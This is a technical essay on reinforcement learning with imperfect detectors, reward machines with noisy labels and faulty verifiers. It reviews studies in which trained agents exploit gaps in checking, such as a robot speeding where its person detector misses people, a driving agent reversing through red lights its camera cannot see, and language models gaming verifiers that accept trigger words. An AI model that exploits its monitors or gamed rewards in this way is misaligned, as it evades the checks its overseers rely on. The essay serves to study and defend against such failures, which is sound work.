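Before deployment, an engineer might test the detector on recorded images, 95% from lit aisles and 5% from dim ones. The measured miss rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039, or 3.9%. At that rate, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of only 2.08, so a penalty of 3 seems to leave a comfortable margin. But the trained robot drives only through the dim aisle, so its on-policy miss rate is 40%.

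The on-policy miss rate is a weighted average of the miss rates in individual states, where each state's weight is its share of the states the policy visits with a person present. Training changed these weights but left the detector unchanged. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this control-based shift, in which a new policy changes which states the system visits but not how likely the perception software is to produce a given output in a given state. They contrast it with deployment shift, in which those probabilities change too, as they would if dust settled on the lens. Separate miss rates for the lit and dim aisles would therefore have warned the engineer, and they would have stayed valid after the robot changed its route, though not after dust settled on the lens. They also wouldn't help much if the dim aisle had one especially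 dark corner that the robot could learn to prefer.

Some researchers measure errors on the states that a trained policy visits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does this for a "hazard critic", a learned model that classes an action as feasible or not. On three simulated tasks with drones, cars and ant-like robots, the critic had classed the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. However, the critic predicts future violations rather than detecting a current fact, and the policy's later actions also contributed to the violations. Showing that training raised the error rate would also require a comparison with a fixed test set.

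More evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier (an answer checker, a set of software tests or another model) decides which answers earn a reward. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer is like a detector that misses a violation, although researchers call this error a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that almost all the published error rates came from fixed sets of answers. In a measurement made outside reinforcement learning, one verifier that judged without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. For verifiers that have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi still class the growth of errors during training as a hypothesis.

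### Several looks at the same person

A robot takes many pictures as it drives past someone, which should make it less likely to miss them. If each of five pictures misses the person with probability 0.40, independently of the others, all five miss with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If one detection is enough to trigger the penalty, the dim aisle is then worth about 7.03 and the robot takes the detour.

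Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the worker's dark overalls blend into the shelf behind them, they do so in every picture, and the detector gives the same result for all five. The robot then avoids the penalty on 40% of its trips, however many pictures the camera takes.

Most real errors probably lie between these extremes. In a simple model, all five pictures share the same error on a fraction ρ of the trips and have independent errors on the rest. The probability that every picture misses is then 0.4ρ + 0.4⁵(1 − ρ), and ρ is also the correlation between misses in any two pictures. With ρ = 0.5, the probability is about 21%, twenty times what it would be if all the errors were independent. A correlation of that size is plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although some of that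 may only reflect how hard each problem was. Adding more detectors may not help much, since in another study they cite, nine leading language models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

Li and colleagues show that the same mistake can corrupt a rule layer that tracks probabilities. If the layer treats repeated outputs of one model as independent evidence, its confidence grows with every query, even when the later queries add no information. A simulated mining robot learned to benefit from this by digging repeatedly in one spot.

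Persistent errors also undermine the penalty of 3.33. Suppose the 40% miss rate in the dim aisle comes entirely from the evening shift, whose workers wear dark overalls that the detector never picks up, while it always detects the day shift. A robot with a clock can learn to speed in the evening and take the detour by day. The evening trips are worth the full 10 whatever the penalty, because m is 1. The deterrence condition has to hold separately in every situation that the policy can distinguish, so the 40% average for the aisle is as misleading as the 3.9% average for the warehouse.

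### Why noise does not simply average out

Reinforcement learning copes with one kind of detector noise, in which the detector misses every violation with the same probability m, wherever and whenever it happens. The optimised objective is then R(π) − (1 − m)L · V(π), which is the intended objective with a smaller penalty. If the 3.9% miss rate were spread evenly over the warehouse, fast driving would be worth about 7.12 in either aisle, so the robot would take the detour, the opposite of its earlier behaviour, even though the average error is the same. It would keep taking the detour until the uniform miss rate reached a third.

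Gupta and Joshi give the corresponding formula for verifiers. If ρ⁺ is the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers, ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects correct ones, and neither depends on anything else about the answer, then the expected reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*,

where r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Errors shrink the difference between right and wrong, but its sign stays the same as long as the bracket is positive. The experiments they review mostly agree with this. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, one model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. The tolerance is not universal, since a different model collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

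Even errors that average to zero can cause a bias when an algorithm chooses among the estimates. Say three routes each have a true expected penalty of 3, and the robot's estimate for each is independently too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The lowest estimate is 2 unless all three are too high, which happens one time in eight, so the lowest estimate averages 2.25. A robot that picks the route with the lowest estimate will therefore underestimate its penalty on average.

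*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines this effect in algorithms that learn to keep a cost under a limit. Gao and colleagues compared the algorithms' predicted costs for various states with the true costs, which they computed by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Two standard methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several environments. Gao and colleagues argue that costly states then look safe and attract the agent if their expected reward is also high. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same effect in planners that rely on a learned model.

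The bias that Gao and colleagues measured comes from the learner's own estimates, and every cost reported in their environment was correct. More experience in a state can correct such an estimate, but not a detector that misses people in the dim aisle, because each further trip gives the learner more evidence that speeding there has a low cost.

### An experiment with planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and repeatable errors. They trained language models to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, and introduced errors into that program. Some errors were random, while others depended on a property of the answer, such as whether it contained a particular word. They also kept the correct program, so they could track both the reward the model received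 and the reward it would have received without the errors.

The table gives the percentage of fresh problems that two of the trained models solved at the first attempt.

| What the verifier wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
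| Anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, but one that accepted a single word destroyed the skill. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

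When the rewarded word was "python", the models wrote something that looked like program code and put an arbitrary number in its output. When it was "Certainly", they mostly went on to calculate correctly after the opening word, which explains why the damage was milder.

In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those slightly too high or only those slightly too low. This verifier made fewer errors than the original at the start of training, yet the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. An engineer comparing the two verifiers on a fixed test set would therefore have picked the one that produced worse models.

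The pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the experiment used text, where a model can simply output a magic word, whereas the warehouse robot has to drive somewhere. Planted errors may also be easier to exploit than natural ones.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied natural errors. They rewarded a language model for meeting lists of criteria in its answers to medical and scientific questions. One language model judged the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger ones judged them again afterwards. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine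 and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and the strong judge in 4.8%. These percentages have a different base from the shares of new credit, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference of 5.5 points between the judges gives little reason to expect such different outcomes. The panel also consists of language models and can be wrong.

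Not every natural error grows in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for injecting their errors, and instead studies errors that come with a deployed set of software tests. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong programs inflated the training reward on these leaky tests, but the errors did not become more common over 800 steps or reduce performance on other tests. They conclude that the policy's ability to find and reproduce an error matters most, and that the error's overall rate matters less.

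Experiments closer to robotics are scarcer. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) rewarded an agent for following an instruction, using models that compare images with the instruction. It found that undeserved rewards did more harm than missing ones in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The undeserved rewards slowed learning and trapped the agent in cycles of useless actions.

### When training will find the misses

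A policy can learn to exploit its detector only if four conditions hold. The first is that the penalty depends on the detector's output, since the dim aisle is worth only 7 when the penalty comes from the true labels.

Secondly, training has to reach the states in question. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that reward errors hardly matter if they affect only outputs that the policy is very unlikely to produce at the start. In their theorem, training with the wrong rewards and training with the right ones lead to policies within a distance ε of each other up to time T, provided that the initial probability of the affected outputs is at most

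2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B limits the size of the numbers that describe each output. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem guarantees very little about a long run. It also covers only a single choice from a fixed list, with exact gradients, not a robot moving through a building. Still, one model in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues illustrates the point. It never wrote the word "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier had been perfect.

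Rare behaviour can still spread if it is useful for other reasons. Egashira and colleagues tested dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Uncommon phrases became more common in training if they tended to accompany correct answers, and mostly disappeared if they tended to accompany wrong ones. The undeserved reward for the phrases that spread then hindered the model. A dim aisle that is also a short cut resembles the phrases that spread, since the robot would go there even without a gap in the detector.

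Third, the policy must be able to distinguish the favourable states and reach them. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the models had trouble producing answers of the right length, and in most runs the verifier accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout. A warehouse robot that tracks its own position can easily find the dim aisle, but it could not exploit misses caused by electrical noise inside the camera because it cannot predict them.

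Finally, a policy benefits from the detector's errors only if they repeat often enough. Egashira and colleagues weakened the "python" trigger so that it worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the word at all. This fits the deterrence condition, in which a loophole has to work often enough to outweigh the loss from using it. How often depends on the gain. In the warehouse example, with a penalty of 3, the dim aisle becomes worth taking once the detector misses more than one person in three.

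## A reward-machine agent that reverses through red lights

In their 2024 study of reward machines with unreliable detectors, Li and colleagues describe a simulated driving agent that learned to cross a junction in reverse, even when the light was red. Its only camera faced forward, so it could not see the light as it backed through, and the software that tracked its violations recorded none. This is probably the closest published case to a warehouse robot that turns its camera away from people, except that this agent still received penalties for the violations its detector missed. It reversed anyway, apparently because of how its software tracked the rule.

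### The decision problem behind the noisy labels

Li and colleagues call their setting a Noisy Reward Machine Environment and write it as a tuple ⟨E, R, L, M⟩. E is the environment without rewards, R is the reward machine, and L is the true labelling function. M is the abstraction model, which serves as the detector. It maps the history h_t (everything the agent has observed and done up to time t) to an estimate of something the task depends on, such as the predicates that currently hold. The policy chooses each action from h_t and M's estimates so far. L is needed only during training, to compute the rewards.

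Their first theorem turns this setting into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete observations. Its hidden state is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the reward machine's. When action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)) and the agent earns δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)). The two problems are equivalent in the sense that every policy for one has a counterpart for the other that behaves identically and earns the same expected return. For the driving agent, the hidden state includes whether it has run a red light on this trip, as well as facts such as the position of a car behind a lorry.

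The second theorem is that replacing M with any other model leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, because M does not appear in this POMDP. M computes its output from the history, which the policy also has, so a policy could reproduce that output or ignore it. As long as the rewards come from L, an optimal policy gains nothing by exploiting even a terrible detector, which can only make a good policy harder to learn. The theorem stops applying once the detector supplies the rewards, because changing M then changes the objective.

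The third theorem concerns an agent that can also see L's labels as it acts. If its observations already reveal the full state, the labels add nothing, because the agent could work them out. Otherwise they may help a great deal. In the paper's example, the world stays in one of two hidden states, and a different action earns the reward in each. An agent with uninformative observations has to guess at every step unless it also sees a label that holds in only one of the two states, which tells it the right action from then on.

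### Three ways to track the machine's state

To decide well, the driving agent needs to know the current machine state u_t, or at least how likely each possible state is. Li and colleagues compare three methods of estimating this distribution, Pr(u_t | h_t).

*Naive* tracking takes one definite set of predicates from M at each step, in effect the likeliest, and feeds it to the machine as if it were correct:

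û₁ = u₁, and then û_t = δ_u(û_{t−1}, M(h_t)).

An error at one step carries over into later ones, as it did in the warehouse when a missed *zone* label reset the machine's memory.

*Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) takes from M a probability for every possible set of predicates σ, and keeps a belief ũ_t, which gives a probability for every machine state:

ũ_t[u] = Σ_{σ, u′} 1[δ_u(u′, σ) = u] · ũ_{t−1}[u′] · M(h_t)[σ].

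The term 1[…] equals 1 if the labels σ take the machine from u′ to u and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive in u. It multiplies the old belief by the new label probabilities, which is correct only if errors at different steps are independent.

*Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) uses an M that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history:

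ũ_t = M(h_t).

One way to get such an M is to train a recurrent network (a network with memory) on histories paired with the true machine states. The idea of predicting the machine state instead of single symbols comes from a workshop paper by Li, Chen and Vaezipoor (2022), *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*.

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given some ideal M, it returns Pr(u_t | h_t) for every history. All three methods are consistent when the observations reveal the full state, but only TDM is consistent in POMDPs generally. Naive tracking fails because it cannot express a probability of 50%. IBU fails because it cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier estimate. Suppose the driving agent backs through the junction and IBU puts the probability of a violation at 40%. If the agent later saw proof that the light had been green, the correct probability would drop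 to zero. But a reward machine that remembers violations has no transition from "violation" back to "no violation", so IBU's estimate stays at 40% or higher.

### Four simulated tasks

The experiments cover one toy problem and three larger simulations.

- In **Gold Mining**, a robot on a small grid earns 1 for digging up gold and carrying it to a depot. Four cells hold gold and two hold worthless iron pyrite. The robot cannot tell the metals apart and has only a fixed probability of gold for each cell. For one of the pyrite cells that probability is 0.6.
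- In **Traffic Light**, the agent drives along a road, picks up a package and returns home, and earns 1 for each stage. It can go forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn. The light stays green and red for random periods, with one step of yellow in between as a warning. If the agent crosses on red, it pays a penalty when it gets home.
- In **Kitchen**, a cleaning agent starts in the foyer of a house and earns 1 for leaving once the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are all taken care of. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, and the agent can check only from inside the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door costs 0.05, and so does each chore.
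- In **Colour Matching**, a robot car reads the name of a colour, has to touch the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal. It loses 0.2 when it touches a wrong pillar.

For the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues ran a random policy for 2,000 episodes, labelled the episodes with the true predicates and machine states, and trained the abstraction models on them. This gave 103,000 steps of training data in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. In Gold Mining they set the probabilities by hand, and TDM there is IBU with the added rule that only the first dig in a cell counts. They also trained an oracle agent, which had the true labels, and a memory-only agent, which learned from its history without the reward machine's structure. They averaged the learning curves over 8 runs.

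TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and reached a similar reward in every task. The memory-only agent made little progress in any task. Naive and IBU did well in some tasks and badly in others, for reasons that are clearest from the agents' behavior.

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at the 0.6 cell, which holds pyrite, and heads for the depot | Digs in the same cells again and again | Digs in several different cells |
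| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, also on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Goes in and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |

In Colour Matching, only TDM estimated the machine state well on recorded trips by a random policy. The detector was least certain when the car stood near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. Li and colleagues think that the trained agents avoided this problem by driving closer, where the detector works. If they are right, this is a control-based shift in the helpful direction, the opposite of the robot that takes the dim aisle. The car had a reason to drive closer because its rewards depended on whether it had really touched the pillar.

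### Why the Naive agent reverses

When the agent reverses into the junction, the abstraction model must estimate the colour of the light. Red is usually less than 50% likely, so the most likely label is "no violation", which Naive tracking passes to the reward machine as if it were certain. IBU and TDM keep a substantial probability that the agent has run a red light. The three agents had the same camera and penalty, and their abstraction models were trained on equivalent data, so the difference between them very likely comes from the tracking method.

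The Naive agent reversed through red lights even though it still paid the true penalty. Li and colleagues attribute this to the method's inability to represent uncertainty. Their training settings suggest how this might work, though nobody has tested this account separately. When the agent drives forwards through a red light, the tracked machine state changes at once to "violation", and the policy can learn that trips in this state end badly. When it reverses through, the tracked state does not record the violation, and the penalty arrives only when the agent gets home. With their discount factor of 0.97, a penalty 20 steps away counts for little more than half its full value. The policy network also has a memory, but training adjusted it over only four steps at a time, so the tracked state was probably the network's main record of what had happened at the junction.

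The objective contained no bonus for undetected violations, although the reversing looks like detection avoidance because the agent breaks the rule in the one direction of travel that hides the light. By the second theorem, a policy that had learned to ignore the tracker and remember its own reversing could have done at least as well. Unlike the robot in the dim aisle, which has learned the best policy for a faulty reward, the Naive agent reversed because it failed to learn the best policy for its reward.

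The evidence is also limited. The paper reports that the Naive agent "often" runs the red light, but gives neither a count of violations nor the share of crossings made on red. It also does not include an agent trained without the red-light penalty, which would show how much the agent would reverse simply for speed.

### Guesses that add up

IBU makes the opposite mistake when its estimate approaches certainty but should stay uncertain. In Gold Mining, one cell has a 0.3 probability of holding gold. After one dig there, IBU correctly estimates a 0.3 probability that the robot has gold. After a second dig in the same cell, the estimate rises to 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k, or about 0.97 after ten. It should stay at 0.3 because the cell either holds gold or it doesn't, and digging again doesn't change that.

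Digging again earned the robot nothing extra, because it was rewarded only for bringing real gold to the depot. Only moves were penalized (0.02 each), so the only downside of digging was the delay. The agent estimated an action's value by weighting each machine state by its probability under the belief, so a rising belief in "has gold" probably raised the estimated value of the trip home, even if the robot had no gold.

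The same arithmetic keeps the cleaning agent out of the kitchen. In the foyer, the abstraction model correctly gives each chore a 1/3 probability of being done already. But IBU treats each step in the foyer as an independent chance, so its probability that a given chore has been done at some point rises as 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, the result is about 98% per chore and about 95% for all three together. The true probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, or under 4%, and it doesn't change while the agent waits in the foyer. Checking the model's predictions one step at a time would not reveal the error, which comes entirely from how IBU combines them.

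Naive tracking gets the kitchen right because each chore happens to be more likely undone than done. It rounds to the most likely label, "not done", so the agent goes in to work. The same rounding hides a red light when red is the less likely label. Whether Naive tracking fails safely therefore depends on whether the dangerous possibility is more or less than 50% likely.

### What more data cannot fix

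The abstraction models first learned from data collected by a random policy, so they could have been out of date by the time a trained agent was driving. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues therefore kept fine-tuning the models on data that the policy itself collected, to check that the tasks stay hard with practically unlimited data from the states the policy visits. The Naive agent still reversed through red lights after this fine-tuning.

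A picture taken while the agent reverses through a crossing contains no traffic light. Suppose the light is red in 40% of reverse crossings and nothing in the history distinguishes them from the rest. More data brings the detector's estimated probability of red closer to 40%, but doesn't help it identify which crossings are red. If the detector must give a yes-or-no label and engineers train it for accuracy, its best strategy is to label every reverse crossing "not red". It is then right 60% of the time, which further training can't improve, but its on-policy miss rate for reverse crossings is 100% because it misses every violation.

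A more capable vision model would have the same trouble, because the picture doesn't show the colour of the light when the agent is reversing. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the abstraction model for Traffic Light, without training it for the task. On recorded trips, it was nearly as effective for Naive and IBU as a model trained on the true labels. They did not train a driving policy with it.

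In the warehouse, this separates two kinds of miss that look the same in a log. A worker in dark overalls in a dim aisle still changes some of the pixels, so a detector trained on enough examples may learn to detect the worker. A worker behind a stack of boxes may not change any pixels, in which case the engineers need a different observation, such as one from a ceiling camera, or a rule layer that can act on the possibility that someone is behind the boxes.

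They could also have the detector report a violation whenever its probability exceeds, say, 30%. This would flag every reverse crossing in the example, and the agent can easily avoid the resulting false alarms by driving forwards. In Kitchen, however, the same threshold would mark every chore as done before the agent had opened the door. They therefore have to set the threshold for each predicate according to which kind of error does more harm.

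### If the detector supplied the reward

Li and colleagues name training without true rewards as future work. Some consequences follow from the formulas, though they did not run these versions.

Suppose the penalty for crossing on red is c and, as before, 40% of reverse crossings happen on red. The true expected penalty per reverse crossing is then 0.4c. If the penalty were based on Naive tracking, no value of c would deter the agent, because the detector misses every one of these violations. If it were based on a correct belief, the software could deduct 0.4c for each reverse crossing. This would penalize some crossings that broke no rule and penalize others too little, but the average penalty would be correct.

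That average holds only if 40% stays correct for the trips the policy makes. The agent can see the light as it approaches, so it could wait until the light turns red, make a U-turn and back through. All its reverse crossings would then be violations, but a detector that judges single pictures would still put the probability at 40%. A model that uses the whole history, as TDM does, could take the earlier sight of the red light into account. Retraining on the policy's own trips would help a single-picture detector too, by raising its estimate towards 100%. If the detector gives yes-or-no labels, however, retraining stops helping once fewer than half of the reverse crossings happen on red, because "not red" is then the more accurate label again. A policy could therefore keep breaking the rule on nearly half of these crossings without being detected.

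In Kitchen, a reward computed from IBU's belief would reward the agent for waiting. An agent that left the house after ten steps in the foyer would earn about 0.95. An agent that did the work would earn 1, minus 0.05 for the door and an average of 0.10 for two chores, or 0.85 before discounting. Waiting would be the better policy, and a learning algorithm that found it would be working correctly. In the published experiment, the idle agent earned nothing, so the problem was at least visible in its reward curve.

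### Later experiments in which the labels pay

Two follow-ups let a learned labelling function supply the reward. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a labelling function on a fixed set of labelled episodes, then trained policies on the rewards that a reward machine computed from the function's labels. This is Naive tracking without the true rewards. They scored the finished policies with the true labels, as is needed to detect exploitation.

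In GeoGrid, a small grid with coloured circles and triangles, one task was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order without touching a triangle. The policies reached a true return of 1.00 out of 1, so they obeyed the rule against triangles even though only a learned detector had enforced it. In a simulated robot arm task, finding and lifting a green box, they reached 0.61 out of 1. The lower score could come from label errors or from the difficulty of the task.

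One of the comparison methods used a single network to predict the reward for a whole task, without separate predicates. On the robot arm tasks, its policy earned a high return according to that network and almost none according to the true labels. The network's error was to reward success that had not happened, rather than to miss violations. The image classifiers described earlier had the same problem. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* lists reward hacking among its limitations and identifies ambiguity in the predicates as an open concern.

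Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, come closer to a replication, because they compare Naive tracking and IBU on new tasks. They get their labels by asking a vision-language model a question about each image, such as whether a drawer is open. They say that Li and colleagues do not specify how to assign reward when the machine state is uncertain, and they propose a rule. At each step, the software uses all the labels so far to estimate the total reward the true machine would have given, and the agent receives the change in this estimate. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the final estimate, so later evidence can cancel a reward given too early.

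They also use a fuller belief update than IBU. It accounts for how often the model labels each predicate correctly, which predicates can hold together, and which events have to come first (a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open). The table gives the share of successful episodes on four robot tasks, averaged over 5 runs. The agents learned from recorded episodes, and success was judged by the true state of the task.

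| Task | Naive | IBU | Fuller belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU did no better than Naive tracking on any of these tasks, which supports the warning that probabilities are not enough if the software combines them wrongly. The differences between the two are small, however, compared with the spread between runs. The task with the largest remaining gap is the only one that depends on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the vision-language model labels least reliably. All the methods performed about equally on two other sets of tasks, where the labels were reliable.

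Parac and Ardon also flipped labels at random in GeoGrid. At a rate of 2%, Naive tracking fell from 0.99 to 0.55 on one task and from 0.95 to 0.70 on another, while the fuller belief scored 0.79 and 0.85. A little random noise did a lot of damage here, whereas language models had coped with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers. The reward machine's memory probably explains the difference. The recorded GeoGrid episodes last 47 steps on average, so a 2% rate means about one wrong label per predicate per episode, and a single wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode.

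The fuller belief is weak against reversing agents because it assumes a single detection rate for each predicate, wherever the agent is. Suppose engineers measure that the detector catches 90% of red-light violations overall and never gives a false alarm. When the agent reverses, however, the detector catches none. The update still treats the detector's silence as good evidence that the light was not red, so it lowers the probability of a violation from 40% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.60), or about 6%. The agent would receive less than a sixth of the penalty it should. This follows from the formula, but Parac and Ardon did not test such a case.

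Most of their policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they could not explore to find new situations where the labels are wrong. They did train policies through live interaction in GeoGrid, and these performed as well as policies trained with detectors that had learned from true labels. But the GeoGrid image shows the whole grid from above, and the detector was correct on nearly every frame, so there were almost no detector errors to exploit. Neither follow-up repeats the Traffic Light task with a penalty that depends on the camera image.

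## Labelling functions that are learned, uncertain or interrupted

Software that turns a detector's output into a probability has to assume something about how often the detector is wrong. Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues' method for learning a reward machine and a policy together, assumes that each predicate has its own yes-or-no sensor with fixed sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity (se) is the probability that the sensor detects the predicate when it is true, so the miss rate is 1 − se. Specificity (sp) is the probability that the sensor reports no when the predicate is false. The software also needs a prior p, the probability that the predicate is true before any sensor reading. Parac and colleagues estimate p from how often each predicate occurs in the environment.

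Bayes' rule combines the three numbers into a posterior, the probability that the predicate is true given the sensor's output:

- After a detection: se · p / (se · p + (1 − sp)(1 − p))
- After silence: (1 − se) · p / ((1 − se) · p + sp(1 − p))

### A sensor that is right 99% of the time

Parac and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee in an office of 12 × 9 = 108 cells. Two cells contain a coffee machine, so the prior probability that a given cell contains one is 2/108. The coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. If the robot made 10,800 visits, spread evenly over the cells, the expected counts would be as follows:

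| | Sensor detects coffee | Sensor is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine in the cell | 198 | 2 |
| No coffee machine | 106 | 10,494 |

After a detection, the probability of coffee is 198/304, or about 0.65. After silence it is 2/10,496, or about 0.0002. Because coffee machines are rare, about a third of detections are wrong even with a very good sensor, while silence is almost conclusive.

A robot that wants coffee has to worry about the detections. Under a prohibition, the silences matter more, because they are what spares the robot a penalty. Suppose engineers calibrate a person detector over the whole warehouse and happen to get the same numbers, and the trained robot then takes the dim aisle at a busy hour. A person is there half the time, and the detector's sensitivity has dropped to 0.6. With the specificity still at 0.99, silence really leaves a probability of

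0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29,

but the software still puts it at 0.0002.

Neither change would do this much damage alone. With the higher prior and the old sensitivity, the probability that people are present when the detector is silent would be 1%. With the lower sensitivity and the old prior, it would be 0.8%. The two effects multiply in odds terms, because the prior odds rise by a factor of 53 and the miss rate by a factor of 40. Training that rewards unpunished speeding can push a policy towards this combination, since speeding is a violation only if people are present and goes unpunished if the detector misses them.

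If the software penalizes each fast trip through the aisle by c times the posterior, the correct average penalty is 0.5c. The warehouse-wide sensor model gives an average of only 0.20c. It is less accurate than a crude system that applies a penalty of c for every raw detection, which would average 0.305c, because the model discounts each detection for false alarms. These are a large share of detections across the warehouse but almost absent in this aisle.

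Updating the prior from the detector's own output is of limited help. The detector reports a person on 30.5% of trips through the dim aisle. Software that still assumes 99% sensitivity would infer that someone is there on about 30% of trips, and would put the probability that someone is there when the detector reports nobody at 0.4%.

Parac and colleagues did not test a case like this one. They note, however, that their method can replace the simple sensor model with any model that gives a probability for every predicate at every step. Engineers could therefore give each aisle its own sensitivity and prior, but they would need true labels from each aisle.

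### How Prob-IRM learns the machine

People designed the reward machines described so far. Prob-IRM instead infers the machine in five steps from noisy records of what the agent did.

1. The agent runs episodes, and the software records the probability of every predicate at every step.
2. The software turns each record into ten definite ones by weighted coin flips. If *coffee* had a probability of 0.65 at some step, it appears there in six or seven of the ten copies on average. The software then deletes empty steps and immediate repetitions.
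3. Each distinct copy becomes an example with a weight. The weight is higher if many copies came out identical, and lower if many other examples ended in the same way, so that common outcomes don't swamp rare ones.
4. ILASP, a program that induces logical rules from examples, looks for the machine with the lowest score. The score is the machine's length plus the weights of the examples it gets wrong.
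5. The policy trains with this machine until the machine predicts the outcomes of episodes too poorly. ILASP then learns a new machine, and the policy starts again from nothing.

In the fifth step, the policy receives the environment's state and a belief over the machine's states, tracked by independent belief updating. Its reward at each step is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure, plus some extra reward for apparent progress. The reward in Prob-IRM therefore comes from the labels, as it would on a warehouse floor without ground truth.

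However, Parac and colleagues still assume one piece of ground truth: the agent knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it ended in success or failure, for instance because a human supervisor can tell. In the office, walking into a decoration ends the episode as a failure. If the sensor misses the decoration, the episode still ends, and the belief does not match the outcome. The software measures this mismatch as −log of the probability that the machine gave to the actual outcome. It triggers relearning when the average passes 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 55% for the actual outcome.

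In the warehouse, the run doesn't end when a robot speeds past a worker it hasn't detected. It finishes with a delivery, as the machine predicts, so the disagreement is zero. Relearning would start only if someone else reported the violation.

Parac and colleagues also found that training itself causes a problem. A policy that makes good use of the current machine mostly collects successful runs along a few paths, so failures become rare in the records, and the learner may discard rare examples as noise. To counter this, they generate artificial examples from the existing machine and add them at a quarter of the normal weight. This preserves rules that earlier data supported, but it can't add a violation that no sensor registered.

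### What the experiments tested

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office and three in WaterWorld, where the agent floats among twelve moving balls in six colours and has to touch balls of certain colours. They compared it with a perfect handcrafted machine, with ISA (an earlier method that learns machines but ignores noise), and with a recurrent network with memory but no machine.

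| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | Matches the handcrafted machine | Degrades with noise | Never reliable |
| Fetch coffee and mail | Matches it | Degrades further | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | Succeeds, but worse at the highest noise | Fails with noise | Fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | Close to the handcrafted machine | Degrades with noise | Learns slowly |
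| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches it | Degrades with noise | Learns slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at every noise level | Fails even without noise | No progress |

ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effect of noise. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their training set-up, which gave ISA all the conflicting examples at once, so that ISA ran out of time.

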